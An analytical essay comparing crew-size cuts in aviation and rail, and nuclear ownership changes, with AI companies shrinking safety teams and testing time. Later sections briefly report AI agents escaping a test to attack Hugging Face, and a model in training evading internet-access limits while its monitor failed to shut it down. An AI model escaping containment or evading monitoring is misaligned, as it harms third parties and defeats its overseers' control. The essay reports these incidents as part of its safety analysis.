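In 1948 the US authorities began requiring new airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds to carry a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. The FAA dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began judging each design by how much work it gave the crew. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 two years later. Pilots fought the change. In 1970 federal arbitrators made United Air Lines keep a third person on its 737s, and in 1977 pilots at Wien, a smaller airline, went on strike when it cut its 737 crews to two.

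The dispute reached a crisis in August 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for a crew of two. The main pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), objected. President Reagan set up a task force the following March after a deal with the union averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its three members, a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general, had 120 days to reach a conclusion. They delivered their findings in July in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981).

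ALPA argued that a third person could watch for other aircraft, take over routine tasks in an emergency and help if a pilot collapsed. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had left the third person too little to do, and that a bored colleague was a distraction. To settle the matter, the task force collected data on 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

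| Accidents, 1971–80 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure than three-person crews, but more per flight hour. The rates imply that flights with two-person crews averaged a little under an hour, compared with about 1.8 hours for three-person crews. Most accidents happen near airports, so the task force reasonably gave more weight to the per-departure rates. The only statistically significant difference was in all accidents per departure, and most of that difference came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which are weak evidence about the effect of crew size.

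The task force concluded that two-person and three-person crews had statistically indistinguishable safety records. But the rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three, which is enough data to rule out a large increase in danger but not a moderate one. By rough arithmetic, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from half to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews.

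Some other evidence favoured the union. In voluntary reports to a NASA database, two-person crews described straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did. In near-collisions where a three-person crew spotted the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37% of cases, despite having a worse view than the pilots. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and the difference did not appear in accidents or recorded violations.

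It also cited a study of landing accidents in which the third person had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of 12 cases. But a study of accidents leaves out every flight on which a warning prevented an accident, so it understates how useful the third person was.

The task force found the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots and saw no safety reason to add a third. It expected the same of the planned Boeing 757 and 767, provided that airlines supplied relief crews on very long flights.

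Two-person crews then became normal on new airliners, and accidents did not increase. Nancy Rose, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the accident rate at large US airlines fell by about 7% a year between 1957 and 1986, after allowing for other factors, and did not rise after the task force's report. US airlines also flew with two pilots throughout the 2010s, when they had almost no passenger deaths. Other safeguards, such as collision-avoidance equipment, had improved by then, so a third person might still have made flying safer, but the record makes a large loss of safety unlikely. ALPA now argues in *Aviation's Safeguard* that the two-person crew was "rigorously tested and proven to be safe" before the union accepted it.

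### Do struggling airlines have more accidents?

The change in crews overlapped with the 1978 deregulation of US airlines, which let new competitors in. McLucas and colleagues urged the FAA to make sure established airlines kept their standards "regardless of pressure to cut costs in the face of new competition". Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether an airline's finances affected its safety, using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986.

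She used a Poisson model, a standard way to analyse counts of rare events. In simplified form, it is:

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, and b measures how accidents change with it. The other factors include average flight length, the airline's experience, its share of foreign flights and the year. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens, which would make low profits look like the cause of the accident.

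Her main estimate of b was −0.969. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, could expect about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The 95% margin of error just includes no effect. The estimate was larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with itself in other years. That comparison removes the effect of any differences in management quality that stay the same over time, so it is less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

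Rose also split the airlines by size. Her estimates imply these increases in accidents when an airline's margin falls by ten percentage points.

| Departures a year | Airlines | Comparing all airlines and years | Comparing each airline with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | 26% more | 32% more |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | 9% more | 20% more |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | No change | 7% more |

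Only the 32% and 20% figures are statistically distinguishable from zero, and Rose could not rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of every size. Data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 showed a clearer difference by size. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents, whereas more profitable large airlines reported more incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may have had easier access to money, or that the FAA may have watched them more closely.

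Rose's study measures profits, not competition or staffing, so it cannot show whether a struggling airline cut maintenance, training or something else. Rose found no increase in accidents after deregulation, so any harm from competition did not outweigh the general improvement in safety. Her results suggest that small airlines that are losing money are the ones to worry about.

A later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University complicates this. He examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Airlines close to their targets were therefore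 at most risk, possibly because managers who can still just reach a target have more to gain from a small saving than those who have already missed it. Madsen doubted that managers cut safety consciously.

### One pilot in the cockpit during cruise

Aircraft makers have since proposed a further cut, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other slept. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned research into whether this could be as safe as having two pilots awake throughout.

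EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, flying with one pilot could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The researchers were mainly concerned that a lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy and would have nobody to catch mistakes, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). The AFM.aero headline overstates the finding, because EASA said new technology could change the answer.

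Small airlines had tried flying with one pilot much earlier. In a 1980 study of US commuter airlines, the NTSB found that 70% of the operators it surveyed had permission to fly on instruments, for example in cloud, with a single pilot. Many of them called the practice "marginally safe", often because of the workload near busy airports.

### Lac-Mégantic

On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. The train began to roll shortly before 1 a.m. and reached 65 mph before derailing in the town of Lac-Mégantic, about seven miles away. The fires and explosions killed 47 people.

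The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* sets out how this happened. The engineer set the hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars, but on none of the 72 tank cars. He then tested whether the hand brakes would hold the train, but he left the locomotives' air brakes on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes were enough by themselves. He left one locomotive running, which kept up the air pressure, and went to a hotel.

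That locomotive later caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. The railway could not reach an employee with locomotive experience, so it sent a track foreman to meet the firefighters. Both the foreman and the firefighters spoke to a controller who was a qualified engineer and had parked trains at Nantes himself, but he was not there to see the train. With the locomotive off, air slowly leaked from the brakes until the train moved.

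The board could not conclude whether working alone had contributed to the engineer's failure to secure the train (Occupational Health & Safety, 2014). A second crew member might have set more brakes or noticed the faulty test, but one with the same poor training might have made the same mistake. According to *Report Reveals Cost Cutting Measures At Heart Of Lac-Megantic Oil Train Disaster* (2014), an article by the campaigning environmental site DeSmog, the railway had not tested any employee on the relevant brake rule since 2009, apart from US staff who failed twice in 2012. The engineer knew the route, having made about 60 eastbound trips on this service in the previous year, about 20 of them alone.

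The investigators were much firmer about how the railway came to use one-person crews. They warned that one-person trains could run without all the necessary safeguards unless there were rules for them or the regulator had to approve and monitor each railway's plans. They also found that the regulator had not audited the railway enough or checked that it corrected known problems. *Backgrounder*, published by the Canadian member of parliament Elizabeth May, reproduces these findings. The disaster is therefore strong evidence against letting railways decide for themselves whether to adopt one-person crews, but it is inconclusive about whether such crews are themselves unsafe. It is also a case of cost-cutting, with no sign that the railway was responding to a rival's plans.

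### The American two-person rule

In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) set a minimum crew of two, with exceptions for one-person operations that do not pose significant safety risks. Some smaller railways may start or continue running one-person trains in limited cases, according to FreightWaves' *Feds mandate 2-person minimum for most train crews*. A railway that gets approval for a new one-person operation must send the regulator an annual safety report.

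The main weakness in the case for the two-person crew rule was the lack of accident data. The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight companies, stressed that there was little evidence connecting crew size to safety, and the regulator had dropped a similar proposal in 2019, as Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews* noted. The association's members would save money on smaller crews, but its objection is hard to dismiss. If hardly any large railway runs one-person trains, there is little data for comparing their safety with that of two-person trains.

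The regulator's better argument was about procedure. Without the rule, a railway could switch to one-person crews without rigorously assessing the risks or even notifying the regulator, according to Metro Magazine. This argument holds even without proof that two people are safer than one, provided one accepts that a company should have to justify a cost-saving change before making it.

The crew rule was still in effect in April 2026, when the Federal Railroad Administration asked for public comments on First Coast Railroad's request to run trains with one person (PRIA, *One-Person Train Crews*, 2026). Its future is less certain, because in August the agency said it was reviewing all its safety regulations, including the crew rule, and repealing those it considered outdated and redundant (Federal Railroad Administration, 2026).

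### Nuclear plants under new owners

US utilities used to run nuclear plants and sell the electricity at prices set by regulators. After states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent power companies. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise profits. Supporters expected better management, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

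Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a method called difference-in-differences to compare several measures of safety before and after the sales. For example, if safety problems fell from ten a year to six at the sold plants and from ten to eight at the unsold plants, the method would treat the fall of two at the unsold plants as the general trend and attribute the other two to the sales. This assumes that the sold plants would otherwise have followed the same trend, which would be wrong if buyers picked plants that were already about to improve.

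Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the plants also generated more electricity. In an earlier summary, published by Bay Area Science in 2012, she reported more cautiously that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased". Both versions contradict the simple prediction that competition makes nuclear plants less safe.

The incentive to avoid shutdowns probably explains part of this. A fault that stops the reactor costs the owner money the same day, so preventing frequent, minor failures is both safer and more profitable. Profit and safety may conflict when the risk is a very rare disaster, and no study of a few hundred reactor-years can measure that risk directly. Hausman also studied ownership, not the number of staff, so her results do not show that plants can safely cut their crews.

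Outsiders also watch the nuclear industry more closely than the others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant, and they stayed when the owners changed, so they were there to notice if a new owner let maintenance slip or left shifts short-handed. Hausman's comparison cannot measure how much this mattered, because sold and unsold plants both had inspectors. Her finding therefore applies to competition under close supervision, and may not carry over to an industry without it.

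*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of US reactor licensing, offers some indirect support. Reactors with longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later reported fewer safety events, even after controlling for many other differences. Longer reviews may have found more faults, but the reactors that went through them may also have differed in ways the study could not observe.

### What counts as a test

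Douglas and the FAA thoroughly examined whether a smaller crew could fly the DC-9-80. Douglas had designed the DC-9 so that either pilot could reach all the flight controls, and the FAA identified ten changes in the new version that would further reduce the crew's work. Two-person jets had already made more than 19 million departures. Douglas then flew over 1,000 hours of tests, and FAA staff took part in 40% of them.

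The most demanding part of the test imitated an airline's schedule. Crews flew three days in a row, by day and night, through busy airports and whatever weather they met. The FAA planned longer hours and more landings than most airlines would ask of their pilots. If the design had failed, the manufacturer would have had to change it or add a crew member.

Even this test had gaps. The FAA used its own pilots rather than airline crews, and did not use full simulators to stage the worst emergencies. ALPA found numerous errors in the pilots' daily logs, although the workload had never been high, and asked how many they would make on a bad day. The FAA also never flew the aircraft with a crew of three for comparison. The task force thought no practical experiment could isolate the effect of crew size, and recommended that the FAA test future aircraft with airline pilots and with combinations of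 broken equipment.

The railway at Lac-Mégantic did not have to pass anything comparable. The engineer of a one-person train had to secure it alone, and the company had no recent test showing that its staff understood the brake rule. Uber also did not need an outside body's approval to merge its two test-operator jobs. Both companies later had accidents with the smaller crews.

Requiring proof of safety before a crew cut also affects competition. An airline in Europe cannot gain an advantage by being the first to leave one pilot alone during cruise, because every airline has to wait for the same decision from EASA. Before 2024, an American railway that wanted to cut its crews could act at once, and its rivals would have had a reason to follow before anyone had shown that the change was safe.

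## Safety teams and testing time at OpenAI, Meta and xAI

An AI company can break up a safety team or shorten its tests without asking a regulator first, much as American railways could cut their crews before 2024. Most of what outsiders know about such changes comes from former employees and the journalists who interviewed them. OpenAI has the longest record of such changes, partly because so many of its former safety staff have spoken publicly, so fewer complaints about another company may only mean that its staff keep quiet.

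### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", its name for keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, led it. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a goal of solving the problem within four years and promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", meaning the computing power such a team needs to train and test experimental models.

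The team lasted about ten months. Half a dozen people familiar with it told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never came close to providing the 20% and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the claims. A 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's short summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

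OpenAI worded the promise loosely, so it is hard to say how badly the company broke it. The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the announcement gave no timetable for handing it over. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and so promised the team 20. Spread evenly over four years, that is five units a year. If OpenAI grew quickly and used 250 units in the first year, the team's five would be 2% of the total, and the company could claim to be on schedule. The New Yorker's figure alone therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are harder to reconcile with the promise, because OpenAI had little reason to ration chips to a team that was still owed most of its share.

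Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its researchers into the wider research division.

OpenAI said it did not want to keep those safety researchers isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who sit beside the people building the models may see problems earlier and get their methods adopted sooner. But they also have to compete for chips inside a division that OpenAI judges largely on how capable its models are, and they no longer have a leader whose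 only job is to argue for them. Outsiders can also no longer ask what happened to a particular team's budget.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that August that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most work, had left. He said their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over Leike's responsibilities. Kokotajlo had resigned in April, so he was counting from outside the company, and his figures cover only one kind of safety work. OpenAI closed two other small teams with related duties, one on readiness for AGI in October 2024 and one called Mission Alignment in February 2026, and moved their members elsewhere in the company.

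### Days instead of months

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff.

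The Financial Times published a broader account in April 2025. It relied on eight unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's testing and also quoted former employees by name. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, which it launched in 2023, but some testers of its new model, o3, had less than a week. A person testing o3 at the time called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

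The sources said the reason was that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. This is more direct evidence that competition shortened a safety review than anything in the record of Uber's test cars, but the sources were describing executives' motives and may not have attended their meetings.

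Two of their complaints concerned which versions of a model were tested. OpenAI had said it would sometimes fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialised material, before testing it for misuse. Testing a fine-tuned model shows how much help a determined person might get from it, for example in making a biological weapon, whereas testing the ordinary version may only show that it tends to refuse. The work requires custom data and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this kind of testing only with older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, gave a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but not for one of any newer model.

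The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. A former technical employee called this bad practice because it means nobody has fully tested the model that customers receive.

OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no rule required fine-tuned tests, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

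The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI first showed o3 in December 2024, four months before its launch, and invited outside researchers to apply for early access, so some testing of earlier versions may have begun long before the final week. Six months of testing also did not guarantee quality. According to daily.dev, The New Yorker reported that members of OpenAI's board had found the safety reviews of GPT-4 incomplete.

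Automation cannot replace all of the lost time. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. A tester with a week would have missed them, even with fast automated tests. The 20 business days in the European code, which OpenAI signed later in 2025, are about four times what some o3 testers had.

These accounts describe 2024 and 2025. They are weak evidence of how much time OpenAI's testers have now, because Heidecke has since left and the company paused some training and held back a model over safety concerns in 2026.

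### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Within a week of the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it tests models for severe harm and what safeguards they need. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own required safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards.

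OpenAI's conditions require it to rigorously confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

The clause is based on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds to what is already available. If anyone can already get instructions for an attack from a rival's model, a company that refuses the same request may inconvenience its customers without protecting anybody. The clause also requires the company to stay more careful than the rival, which limits how far standards can fall. If ten companies adopted the same clause, none could become less careful than the least careful developer, though all could come close.

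That floor may be very low, and a second weak model adds more danger than it first appears to. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop half of all attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 99%. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, someone who tries both models succeeds about 50.5% of the time, so OpenAI's model adds almost nothing to the risk. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 60%, the same person succeeds 70% of the time. A careful reviewer would conclude that the change fails the test of not raising the overall risk, but a hurried one might notice only that OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

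The clause's weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether each condition is met. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI staff advises on such questions and the company's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. They would have to decide just after a rival's launch, when the pressure to launch is greatest. The condition of public acknowledgement should at least let outsiders know if OpenAI ever uses the clause.

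In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building AGI first. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there and now head of its rival Anthropic, put this commitment at the top of a list of safety demands while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. According to a New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, he then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". He says that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that the provision existed, he read it aloud and eventually made a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he does not remember this.

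### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

The team the framework is named after assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

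OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin, who had written up the story without asking OpenAI for comment, added the denial on 18 August and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

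The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects and that nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether people spread across other teams under one executive are still a team.

The answer matters if a danger spans more than one subject. A model might be fairly good at breaking into computers and fairly good at working unsupervised for days. The specialist in each subject could reasonably rate it acceptable, while someone looking at both ratings would see that it could run a long attack alone. Jain can see both, so the arrangement could work if she has the time and staff to combine her specialists' findings, but she risks becoming the only person at OpenAI who combines them.

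According to Constantin, OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a planned public share offering. If so, the pressure came from investors, and a rival's launch date may have played no part.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 2 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext.

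Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical point of contact. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. He said it had told him this only verbally and had not specified what he had said or when. Balesni wrote that he had been told he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. The NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, published by KJZZ, gives both accounts. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

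Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI first said an investigation had confirmed that the researchers mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. It later called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also supplied a memo in which a research leader told staff that the company does not dismiss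 people for raising concerns. OpenAI says it circulated the memo before the three went public.

OpenAI's account is plausible in principle, because any company that has just had a serious security failure has reason to be strict about who reads and shares its internal information. Wang's own version also includes access she no longer needed. The researchers' work lends some support to their account. Two had helped investigate an embarrassing failure, and Balesni was working on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

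Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who left in July, wrote that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but that it was vital to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. OpenAI had not disclosed what kind of information was involved by 9 October.

The dismissals could weaken OpenAI's internal review even if the company is telling the truth. Its remaining researchers know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that at least one of them had been talking to METR as part of his work, but they do not know which conversation went too far. Cautious employees will probably talk to outsiders less, including about things that OpenAI would want them to share. Boeing's 2016 survey of its own reviewers showed a similar fear.

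The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, which Altman had extended in September. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Whether OpenAI keeps that promise will be better evidence of its motives than either side's statements.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in the same week. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the writing of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in which he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026).

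Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards as they appear. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports his argument that this method all but guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures grow more serious as the models become more capable. If one of them could be irreversible, the company may get no chance to correct it.

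He gave the Hugging Face attack as one example. In another, which came after OpenAI had tightened its security, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, although it was supposed to. Robinson also mentioned that Anthropic had admitted to accidentally switching off some of its own safeguards through wrong settings. He saw such errors as the natural result of working fast, and wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, where designers add layers of protection because they assume equipment and people will sometimes fail.

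He blamed competition less than the Financial Times' sources did. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", but blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. If he is right, a company like OpenAI would be careless even without competitors, because its staff have succeeded through confidence and expect to go on succeeding, though a rival's launch may still encourage that optimism.

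In a Business Insider interview relayed by Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he said he could have stayed and fought for big changes to staffing and culture, but his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time for anything else. Twelve launches in three and a half years is at least one every three and a half months, close to the industry's usual interval. At that pace, a safety team can meet every deadline and still never have a free month to improve its methods.

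OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

Some readers doubted Robinson's motives. 爱范儿 quotes commenters who wanted anyone resigning on grounds of conscience to disclose how many company shares they held and how much they had cashed in. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Disclosure would be useful, but it would not show whether the monitoring system failed to shut down the model. On that point, Robinson was repeating OpenAI's own report.

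The essay is strong evidence of how the work looked to someone near the centre of it, but weaker evidence for the remedy he proposes. Aviation and nuclear power do have better safety records than young industries. However, Boeing's reviewers had legal duties and formal independence, and the 737 MAX still went into service with a fatal flaw.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

The best-documented change at Meta concerns its products rather than its most advanced AI models. For years, staff reviewers had to check whether a new feature might breach users' privacy, harm children or help spread dangerous content before it could launch. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission also requires Meta to review its products for privacy risks.

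In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of risks the AI had identified and conditions to meet before launch. The team would then confirm that it had met the conditions. People would still review a project if the product team asked or if the project raised new and complex issues.

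Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited the automated decisions, and that human experts would still handle new or complicated ones. It said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Automation can improve this kind of review. Many changes to an app are trivial, and a reviewer who reads hundreds of them a month will get bored and miss things, as safety operators do. Clearing the trivial changes automatically could give reviewers more time for the rest. But product managers want to launch, and they supply the answers that determine whether a feature looks routine, so a risky feature could be cleared as trivial. Boeing had the same opportunity to make a system look routine when it chose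 how to describe MCAS to the FAA.

Whether reviewers gained time also depends on how many Meta kept. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta was cutting more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, which carried out such reviews. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance, told staff that Meta had built enough technical controls to need fewer people in some areas. The company described the cuts as a sign that the programme had matured.

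Suppose 200 people did 10,000 reviews a year, or 50 each. If automation took over 90% of the reviews and 100 people stayed, each would have only ten, with much more time for each review. If automation took over only 40%, each would have 60. Meta has published neither the share of reviews it automated nor the number of reviewers who stayed, so the cuts could have left its reviewers with either more or less time per review. The reports date from 2025, and Meta may have changed the balance since.

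### Former employees' accounts of xAI

There is less evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and most of it comes from anonymous sources. In January 2026, users were getting its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including some who appeared to be children. CNN reported that xAI's safety team, already small compared with its rivals' teams, had lost several members in the weeks before, and that Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok. xAI's press office sent journalists an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

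SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, took over xAI that February, and many employees left. Two former employees then told The Verge that xAI disregarded safety. One called safety "a dead org" at the company, and the other said Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety measures as a form of censorship. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at his companies rather than the task of a separate department.

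Musk has a point about separate safety departments, since NASA had safety offices at every centre before the Challenger accident and they did little to prevent it. But a company that makes safety everyone's job also needs someone who can stop a launch, and Uber's self-driving unit shows the risk of giving that responsibility to a head of operations who also manages the schedule. Musk did not say who has that responsibility at xAI.

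Accounts from two unnamed people are weak evidence about a whole company, especially when those people left unhappily. xAI's publication record is easier to check. Researchers at rival companies criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, which it published the following month. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said at the time of the release that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders could not assess those tests until the report appeared, weeks after the public began using the model.

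People also leave AI companies for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, and resignations were common across the industry that winter. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* lists departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and warned that "the world is in peril" without saying exactly why he was leaving. Resignations also don't show whether a company replaced the people who left.

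### What outsiders can count

Outsiders can only roughly estimate the number of safety staff, using professional profiles, job advertisements and the author lists of safety reports. They learn much more about departures than about new hires, because someone who resigns over safety may write an essay about it, while a new recruit seldom does. Kokotajlo counted the long-term safety researchers at OpenAI by relying on his knowledge of former colleagues, which an outsider could not have done.

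The share of computing power a company gives to safety work is almost impossible to check, because companies keep both the safety figure and the total secret. Even when disclosed, the share can mislead. If a company gives 100 of its 1,000 chips to safety work and a year later gives 500 of 10,000, its safety computing has grown fivefold while the share has fallen from 10% to 5%. The better measure depends on the work. Research into controlling ever larger models needs more computing as the models grow, but a fixed set of tests on a finished model may not.

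Even the number of days spent testing a model depends on when the count starts. Suppose testers get an early version 90 days before launch, a nearly final one 30 days before, and the finished model five days before. The company can say that it tested for three months, a tester can say that she had a month, and a critic can say that the released model was tested for five days. OpenAI and the Financial Times' sources may have disagreed about o3's testing time for roughly this reason.

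A company could settle that argument by publishing the three dates in each safety report, along with which tests it ran on which version. Competitors would learn little of use beyond how long its launches take.

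## Models delayed or withheld by AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same business customers, yet in 2026 both interrupted some of their training and withheld a model from the public. These decisions are the strongest evidence that a company can slow down despite competition. But nearly all the information about them comes from the companies themselves, and each had reason to want to look careful after its models got into outside systems during tests.

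### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough. It dropped that promise in the version it adopted in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

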